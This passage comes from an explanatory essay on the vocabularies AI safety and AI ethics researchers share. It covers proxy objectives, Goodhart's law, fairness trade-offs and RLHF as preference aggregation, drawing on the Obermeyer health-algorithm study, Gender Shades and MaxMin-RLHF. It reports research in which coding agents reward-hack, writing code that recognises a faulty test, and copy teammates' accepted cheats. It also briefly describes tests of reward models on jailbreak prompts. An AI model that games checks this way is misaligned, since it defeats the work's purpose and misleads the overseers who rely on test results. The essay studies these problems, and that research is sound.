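The list works less well for other terms. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanisms inside a system and "interpretability" for what its output means in context. Safety researchers call the study of those mechanisms "mechanistic interpretability", which is almost the reverse of NIST's usage. Alignment is not on the list. NIST also says that identifying a trade-off, such as one between privacy and accuracy, does not tell anyone how to resolve it. NIST is revising the framework.

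The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much larger. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative) sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Unfair discrimination and an AI pursuing its own goals are separate subdomains, so neither community's main worry is placed under the other's.

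The repository also sorts risks by cause, which the two communities have long disagreed about. Whoever classifies a risk must attribute it to an AI's action or a human's, or mark it as ambiguous. The two communities would often classify biased hiring software differently.

People have nevertheless used these categories for joint work. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the MIT team and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to shared taxonomies. In such work, one person can show another that a document is in the wrong category. The project shows that the vocabulary is usable, but it is little evidence of whether the two communities exchange ideas, because the two organisations do not represent them.

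The International AI Safety Report has moved away from a list of risks common to both communities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the new one leaves to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. This looks more like a division of labour than an expulsion of the ethics community, because Carina Prunkl was a lead writer, Atoosa Kasirzadeh was in the writing group and Alondra Nelson was a senior adviser. The report still covers lost jobs and sexual images made without consent, which was Harris's example at Bletchley, but it contains little about discrimination.

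AI companies' safety frameworks tend to be even narrower. Silva notes that most set no threshold for discrimination that would require the company to act, though NVIDIA and Cohere are partial exceptions.

### Which terms pass the test

The table gives a typical meaning in each community, with a text that uses or describes it. Individual researchers often depart from these meanings.

| Term | AI safety community | AI ethics community | Comparison | Usable for a joint task? |
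|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing catastrophe (Yudkowsky, in Albergotti) | Keeping everyday risks, including discrimination, acceptably low (Tech Policy Press) | Overlap | No |
| Alignment | Behaving as creators or operators intended (*Singapore Consensus*) | A question of whose values the system expresses (Smart and colleagues) | Conflict if the intention is unjust | Only with a named target |
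| Harm | Dangerous or abusive output (*Singapore Consensus*) | Injury to particular people or groups (Silva) | Differ in emphasis | Yes, if both are measured |
| Risk | Dangers at the frontier of capabilities (Bengio and colleagues) | Harm from the normal use of existing systems (Tech Policy Press) | Differ in emphasis | For sorting, not for ranking |
| Bias | Sometimes users' excessive trust in outputs (CADE) | Unfair treatment of groups (Silva) | Differ in emphasis | Yes, once the kind is named |
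| Robustness | Behaving as intended on unfamiliar or hostile inputs (*Singapore Consensus*) | Working equally well for different groups (Silva) | Overlap | Yes |
| Transparency or interpretability | Understanding a model's internal computations (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Documentation, and explanations for affected people (Silva) | Differ in emphasis | Rarely |
| Audit or evaluation | Testing for dangerous capabilities before release (Bengio and colleagues) | Showing whose values a system enacts in use (Johnson) | Overlap | Yes, against a stated standard |
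| Oversight or accountability | Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Making developers answer for harm (Smart and colleagues) | Differ in emphasis | No |

Of the words the two communities share, robustness is the one they agree on most closely. They may care about an unfamiliar accent for different reasons, but both would test a speech recogniser on the same recordings, and both would object if its developers called it robust after testing only one accent. The two communities can also use "bias" with nearly the same meaning once people say which kind they mean and how they will measure it.

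Both communities also use "evaluation" in much the same sense, and each has a word for a misleading one. Fearnley and Habli discuss "safetywashing", presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Bo and colleagues use "human-washing" for studies that include human participants only superficially, to make the results look valid. Someone from the other community could understand and check either accusation. The two communities agree a little less on "audit". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses "auditing" to mean inspecting a model's internal mechanisms, whereas an ethics researcher would usually expect an audit to look at a system's effects on people.

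Transparency and interpretability both refer to making a model's workings understandable, but people want them for different purposes. An accurate account of a model's internal computations might help an engineer predict its behaviour but be useless to a woman who wants to know why it rejected her loan application. She might only need to know which fact to correct, and that would help the engineer very little.

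Oversight and accountability are further apart in meaning. Safety researchers test methods of oversight by "sandwiching", in which a model has more knowledge than its supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers from the model, and the expert judges whether the supervisor succeeded. Someone concerned with accountability would first ask who should compensate a patient if the supervisor approves a wrong diagnosis, which the experiment doesn't settle.

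Robustness, bias and evaluation therefore form a small pidgin that the two communities can work in. They can also share "harm" when researchers measure both outputs and effects on people, and "risk" when the task is to sort dangers rather than rank them. Galison might call even this a jargon, because people have to agree on the meanings again for each task. Safety and alignment, the two words that appear most often in public arguments, seem shared, but the communities mean different things by them. One expert told Bo and colleagues that across the divide "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". That is believable for two people testing a speech recogniser, but much less so for two people deciding whether the landlords' program is aligned.

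## A shared technical problem: objectives that stand in for what is wanted

A computer can only optimise what it can measure, and what people want from a system is often hard to measure. Developers therefore give the system a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, a hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but its records mostly contain diagnoses and bills. A software company wants correct code, but an automatic check can only show whether the code passes certain tests. AI ethics and AI safety researchers have both studied what happens when such a proxy fails, mostly without citing each other.

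### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

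Outside researchers can rarely see what a commercial algorithm optimises, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, objective and predictions, as well as data on the patients' later health. The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients were less healthy, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

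The difference came from spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. The algorithm correctly predicted that the hospital would spend less on Black patients, and the hospital treated that prediction as a sign that they needed less care.

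A small example shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose care costs 0.7 per unit of need in group A and 1 per unit in group B, and a programme admits anyone whose cost is at least 8.

Need required in group B = 8 / 1 = 8

Need required in group A = 8 / 0.7 ≈ 11.4

Someone in group A with a need of 10 costs 7 and stays out, while someone in group B with a need of 8 gets in, even though every cost in this example is accurate. A stricter threshold widens the gap. At 16, members of group A must have a need of about 22.9 to get in, 6.9 more than members of group B, compared with 3.4 more at the original threshold.

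The study's best-known result is that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital had a tool that could do this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, less than the original 17.7%, so anyone who checked only whether their share was proportionate would have found nothing wrong.

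As a more practical test, the team retrained the algorithm with three different targets and tried each version on patients held back from training. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each version.

| Trained to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
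| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. But it also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, a drawback for a hospital trying to save money.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data for 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change the model's target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same scores. Doctors had corrected much less of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that would have resulted from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

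### What optimisation does to a proxy

The hospital's proxy had systematic errors, but even a proxy with purely random errors becomes misleading once someone selects for high scores. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true value and error are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. A formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a correlation of about 0.71 between score and true value, high enough that many people would accept the score as a good proxy. Now someone picks an option that scores 4.

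Expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error) = 4 × 1/2 = 2

On average, half of a high score is luck, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. The gap between score and value grows from 2 to 4. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests.

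In this case the true value still rises with the score, so further optimisation helps, even though the results are disappointing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the word "benign" for a similar case in which the goal varies more than the error does.

Results from language models have been less reassuring. RLHF uses a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers human raters prefer, and which must combine the preferences of raters who disagree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when developers optimise hard against such a model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. In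 one method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

The true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula:

True score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from those the language model would normally give, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and all the improvement is gone by d = α/β. The formula came from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question and still held with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

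Independent, normally distributed error cannot produce such a fall, so some other mechanism must have caused it. One possibility is extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy tracks the goal among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. This is harder to anticipate because tests on ordinary options don't reveal the problem. The "true" score in these experiments was itself a model's output, so they didn't measure how much human raters would have disliked the over-optimised answers.

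### Reward hacking in current agents

A system reward-hacks when it gets a good score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, like the cleaning robot that switches off its own camera. AI coding agents now do this on real programming problems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments in which one of the tests visible to an agent had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to write code around particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

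When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most, worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated.

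The agents also cheated more often when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no other agent to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading this, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it, although the faulty test was present in both cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

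*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the goal. The argument draws on economics, where Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. It explains well why an incomplete test creates a constant incentive to cheat. But one model exploited the faulty test almost every time it saw an accepted cheat and another never did, so the gap alone does not determine how a system will behave. A defender of the argument could reply that Claude Opus 5.5 may exploit gaps that nobody has tested.

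Asking agents to check their own work did not consistently reduce reward hacking in *BAITBENCH* (2026). Its machine-learning tasks contained planted shortcuts, and agents were told that a higher score did not count if it depended on one. In a further 71 runs, agents also had to record whether each of their experiments was valid and why. That sample was too small for a precise estimate of the effect.

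### Where the analogy stops

The health algorithm predicted cost, the quantity its developers had chosen, and did not search for ways that cost differed from need. When they chose a better quantity, most of the bias disappeared. Repairing a test may not be enough with a capable agent, because the agent may find another flaw that its developers have not noticed. Safety researchers therefore have to worry about flaws nobody has found yet. As a precaution, Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

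People also look for such gaps. Some American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) reports that schools manipulated these ratings and that teachers narrowed their lessons to what the tests covered. Both responses resemble the behaviour of Holmström and Milgrom's workers and what safety researchers call reward hacking.

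Ethics researchers also ask who bears the error. In the example with independent errors, no group loses more than another. Halving every score would give a realistic estimate of each option's value without changing which option wins. In the hospital, the errors fell mainly on Black patients. Correcting the cost figures directly would have meant multiplying them by a different number for each group, which would have required giving the algorithm each patient's race. Predicting illness instead of cost avoided the need to include race.

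They also ask who chose the proxy. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Reducing costs was also one of the programme's aims. For a manager who cared only about the budget, cost was the goal itself, and the algorithm did what its operator wanted, like the landlords' program that rejects tenants who complain. We can call cost a bad proxy only if we have decided that patients' needs should count for more than the budget.

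In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues judge a system against what its designer had in mind, which leaves little room for harm that comes from the designer's objective itself. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at AI Now, object in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that such an objective may harm other people. One of their examples is a contest Netflix held, which improved its recommendations but exposed subscribers' private viewing records. Code that an agent has written to fool a test may also harm people, but Vaid's experiments did not look at users.

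### Construct validity as a shared tool

Jacobs and Wallach recommend a method that social scientists have long used for this problem. They distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the measurable thing that stands in for it. Need is a construct, and next year's medical bill is one operationalisation of it. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurements capture the construct and are useful for the purpose, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

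The method should work for safety research too, because a reward is also a measurement. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models and evaluation metrics can both rely on spurious correlations. The table applies the seven aspects first to the hospital's proxy and then to the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. The entries for the hospital's proxy draw on Jacobs and Wallach's discussion and on Obermeyer and colleagues' data.

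| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need | Passing the test as a measure of correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, sicker patients usually cost more | Yes, correct code usually passes tests |
| Content | Does it cover the construct and nothing else? | No, it also reflects access to care | No, one expected answer is wrong |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures? | Partly, but counting illnesses selects different patients | No, a sound hidden test would disagree |
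| Discriminant | Does it pick up something unrelated? | Yes, differences in spending by race | Yes, skill at recognising test inputs |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts? | Poorly, since equal scores went with unequal health | Poorly, since the cheat can fail on other inputs |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what we already know? | No, it makes Black patients look less in need | No, it ranks a cheat above correct code |
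| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker patients miss extra care | Other agents copy accepted cheats |

A developer who checked only plausibility would approve both proxies. The last row is the most unusual because it counts the effects of using a measurement as part of its validity. Ethics researchers need that row to discuss who is harmed, and it also covers cheating that spreads from one agent to another.

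Jacobs and Wallach say that the method could have helped people anticipate some of these harms, but it may look better than it is because they tried it on cases that other researchers had already exposed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the health algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. That is probably true of a check that compares predicted costs with actual ones. The argument is less convincing against the full list, because comparing the health of Black and White patients with equal scores reveals the problem. But someone has to think of making that comparison. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* makes this more likely by having reviewers ask whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

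The method also gives no way to choose between values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute had different ideas of fairness, rather than poor measurements of the same idea, and that the mathematics hid this from the people the scores affected. "Aligned" and "helpful" seem to be contested in the same way, so a reward model for helpfulness cannot be valid until someone specifies which idea of helpfulness it should measure.

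### Work that draws on both literatures

The main article by Obermeyer and colleagues has 45 references, none to work from the AI safety community, and Vaid cites no research on fairness. Two papers are a tiny sample, but they are consistent with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's warning that researchers in one field may rediscover ideas from the other without citing it.

Raji and Dobbe drew on both AI ethics and AI safety when they applied the problem of scalable oversight, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, to a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM built with its Watson system. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on it over five years. Because privacy law prevented access to patient records, the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. A new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers on evidence that included only four lung-cancer patients, but Watson did not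 change its recommendations. The centre closed the project before doctors trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. A safety researcher can read this as a case of a proxy standing in for an objective that was impractical to check. Raji and Dobbe also conclude that some medical tasks are a poor fit for machine learning, which is a judgement about whether to build the system at all.

Dobbe also co-wrote *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The paper treats mathematical criteria for "safety" and for "fairness" as attempts to close the same gap between what society needs from a system and what engineers know how to build. Andrus and colleagues likewise ask researchers in both fields to examine what they leave out when they turn a social problem into something to optimise.

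*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) drew on Jacobs and Wallach's work on fairness metrics, using construct validity to criticise how developers evaluate AI agents. This is borrowing rather than trade in Galison's sense, since fairness researchers did not have to supply or check anything. A joint test of a reward model would be closer to trade. Safety researchers would search for answers that exploit the model, and ethics researchers would measure which users those answers harm.

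## A shared technical problem: averaging over people who differ

Even with a good proxy, a developer has to combine results for many people into one number, usually by averaging them. Most training objectives are averages over examples, and most benchmarks report average accuracy. A system can do very well on both while failing a small group of people much of the time. AI ethics researchers found such failures in software that classifies people, and safety researchers worry about them in systems used in unfamiliar conditions. RLHF has a version of the problem because it averages over what people want.

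### Large errors behind a good average

By 2017 several companies sold programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Tests on the usual photo collections showed little about how well these programs worked for dark-skinned people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They then ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

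| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Poor photographs probably don't explain the gap. Some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting, but the South African portraits were consistent and showed people of many skin tones, and among those, the only people Microsoft's program misclassified were darker-skinned women.

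The average itself depends on who is in the test. It is the sum of each group's error rate multiplied by its share of the faces:

IBM's average error = 0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1%

In one of the older collections, darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men were 59.4%. With that mix and the same error rate for each group, IBM's average error would have been about 5.1%. The average would have fallen by more than half without the program improving for anyone.

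### Training for the worst group

One response is to change what training minimises. Ordinary training looks for the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that give the lowest average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The worst-group objective replaces that average with a maximum:

Choose the parameters that minimise the largest average loss of any group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on three tasks where a model could take a shortcut. For the Waterbirds task, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model could score well by using the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair,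 and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" often signalled a contradiction.

The table shows accuracy on new examples, after the researchers had tuned each method.

| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
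| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group gained between 11 and 41 percentage points, and the average fell by at most 3.5. A simpler remedy, showing the model rare groups more often, worked almost as well on the images, but on the sentences it did worse than ordinary training.

At first, though, the method hardly worked. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy was 41.1% under either objective, because a large network can memorise its training examples. Its training loss is then close to zero for every group, including the rare ones, so the new objective has almost nothing left to reduce. The failures appear only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by penalising large parameters or stopping training early, so that the network could no longer fit every training example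 and the objective affected which groups it made mistakes on.

The same method serves both fairness and robustness. If the groups appear in new proportions when people use the system, the new average loss is still a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For ethics researchers, limiting the largest loss sets a minimum standard for the group that the system serves worst. It also protects against distributional shift, the safety researchers' concern in the example of the cleaning robot on the factory floor. A change in the mixture of faces could raise IBM's average error from 5.1% to 12.1%, but with those group error rates, no mixture could raise it above 34.7%.

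Sagawa and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* as a reason to care about the problem, and an award from Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder, paid for their work. Safety money thus supported a method that helps with one of the best-known problems in AI ethics.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. A model that handles waterbirds on land may still fail on birds in snow. The method also needs a group label for every training example, and companies often do not know their users' race or first language.

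Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had already proposed a method that doesn't need group labels. It minimises the worst average loss across all populations that differ from the training data by up to a set amount, called the radius. Training then gives extra weight to whatever the model gets most wrong, which will include any group it neglects. Researchers must still guess how small the smallest group might be. If its share is α, the radius must be (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group that makes up 20% of users but 361 for one that makes up 5%. A radius that large includes populations that will never exist, and guarding against them can make the model needlessly cautious. The method also cannot distinguish a neglected group from badly recorded data.

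Hashimoto and colleagues had another reason to distrust averages, which was that people who get bad service leave, so the next version of the model is trained on fewer of them. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and equally accurate service. Small random differences led a few more users to leave from one group, retraining made that group's service worse, and after 500 rounds hardly any of its users remained. Hashimoto and colleagues describe their approach as an application of John Rawls's difference principle, which favours arrangements that do the most for the worst-off group.

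### Why measures of fairness conflict

Anyone who wants to protect the worst-served group must decide which errors to count. ProPublica and the company that sold COMPAS counted different ones, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right about the same data.

Take a group of 1,000 defendants in which a share *p*, the base rate, will reoffend. The program misses a share of the reoffenders, the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly labels 1,000 × *p* × (1 − FNR) people high-risk. If the share of high-risk labels that are right is PPV (positive predictive value), each correct label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong labels divided by the 1,000 × (1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend:

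FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups with different base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, which was the company's standard. But someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get that label in the first group as in the second, which was ProPublica's complaint. If the label adds a year to a sentence, people who would never have reoffended serve an extra 2.4 months on average in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The developer can equalize the false positive rates only by making the label less reliable in one group or by missing a larger share of reoffenders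 in one group than in the other.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. ProPublica's ratio was higher partly because the program also missed a smaller share of Black defendants who reoffended than of white defendants who did.

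Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give each person a probability. They wanted the scores to be calibrated, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. They also wanted people who will not reoffend to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and people who will reoffend to have the same average score, *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

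p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which means x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the equation holds for both only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the program must predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conflict remains when the three conditions are relaxed slightly, and that it applies equally to judges who estimate risk without software.

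These results take the base rates as given, but courts mostly record arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The same conflict arises outside criminal justice, for example when a company screens chatbot users for attempts to build weapons and dangerous requests are more common in some countries than in others.

### How a reward model combines preferences

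In RLHF, the standard reward model gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

Probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether the other 40% are nearly indifferent or find A appalling, because a comparison records only which answer a rater chose, not how much it mattered to them.

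Training the language model on these scores can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats RLHF as a kind of voting. In the idealised training it describes, the odds of A over B are multiplied by e^(β × 0.41), where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 10, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

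Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of students worse off by one unit and the other 20% better off by twenty. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 3.2 units, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

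When raters compare more than two answers, the reward model's ranking of any two also depends on how raters compare them with the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes against a randomly chosen alternative. This happens because the best-fitting scores predict each answer's average correctly, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

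For example, suppose C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Votes against the other two | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to both alternatives. Without the paraphrase, A would have won. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to language models, which can produce any number of paraphrases. As a routine data-cleaning step, many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. That amounts to Copeland's rule, which counts the contests an answer wins, and here it changes the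 winner from B back to A.

B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Borda counting favours answers that many people can accept, which protects minorities from some answers they hate, though critics say it also favours bland answers.

More comparisons would not solve the Pell Grant problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Developers also need some information about how strongly people feel, but most methods treat every preference as equally strong. *MixDPO* (2026) tries to model differences in strength. However, giving more weight to strong feelings favours people with extreme views, and raters who learn of the weighting have a reason to exaggerate.

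### Jailbreaks as a result of averaging

The same mathematics partly explains a failure that safety researchers study. Anthropic published a set of comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these comparisons and tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so in 3.7%. The model trained on both did so in 25.1%. Its training didn't identify which standard each rater had used, so it averaged the two, and a very helpful answer could earn a high score despite being dangerous.

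To fix this, they predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or used different standards. When the researchers judged answers by the bottom of the range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of pairs, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was only two points lower than the pooled model's. This resembles the worst-group objective, since an answer must score reasonably well by every standard the raters might have used. The experiment tested reward models, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently.

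### Max-min RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-group idea directly to preferences. It first measured how much a minority loses when developers pool everyone's ratings. With equal numbers of raters from two groups, a single reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

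Their method starts with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then it trains the language model in steps, each time improving the answers for whichever group is currently least satisfied.

On one dataset, a model trained on pooled ratings with a ten-to-one majority beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min model beat it in 57.5% and 60%, respectively. On all three datasets, the max-min model served the minority better than any pooled model did, even one trained on equal numbers from each group, and the majority lost about one point at most.

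These results are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 was used both to simulate the raters and to evaluate the answers. The experimenters created two groups with clearly different tastes and set the method to look for two. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be chance. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the method can find groups built into the data, but real people seldom fall into such distinct groups. Smart and colleagues object more generally to "alignment without humans", in which researchers treat real raters as too slow, expensive or unreliable.

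A max-min rule can also give a small group a lot of power. If one cluster of raters wants a chatbot to help with fraud, the rule will favor raising that cluster's satisfaction until some other group is less satisfied. The developer can exclude that cluster, but would then be deciding whose preferences count.

### Pluralistic alignment and voting rules

Max-min training still produces one model for everybody. Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of building systems that reflect people's different values. Sorensen and others identified three forms of it in 2024. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) summarises these as covering several perspectives, being steerable and representing a population's preferences. If asked about assisted dying, a model of the first kind would describe the main positions. A steerable model would answer from a Catholic perspective if a user asked it to. A representative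 model would support assisted dying about as often as people in the population do.

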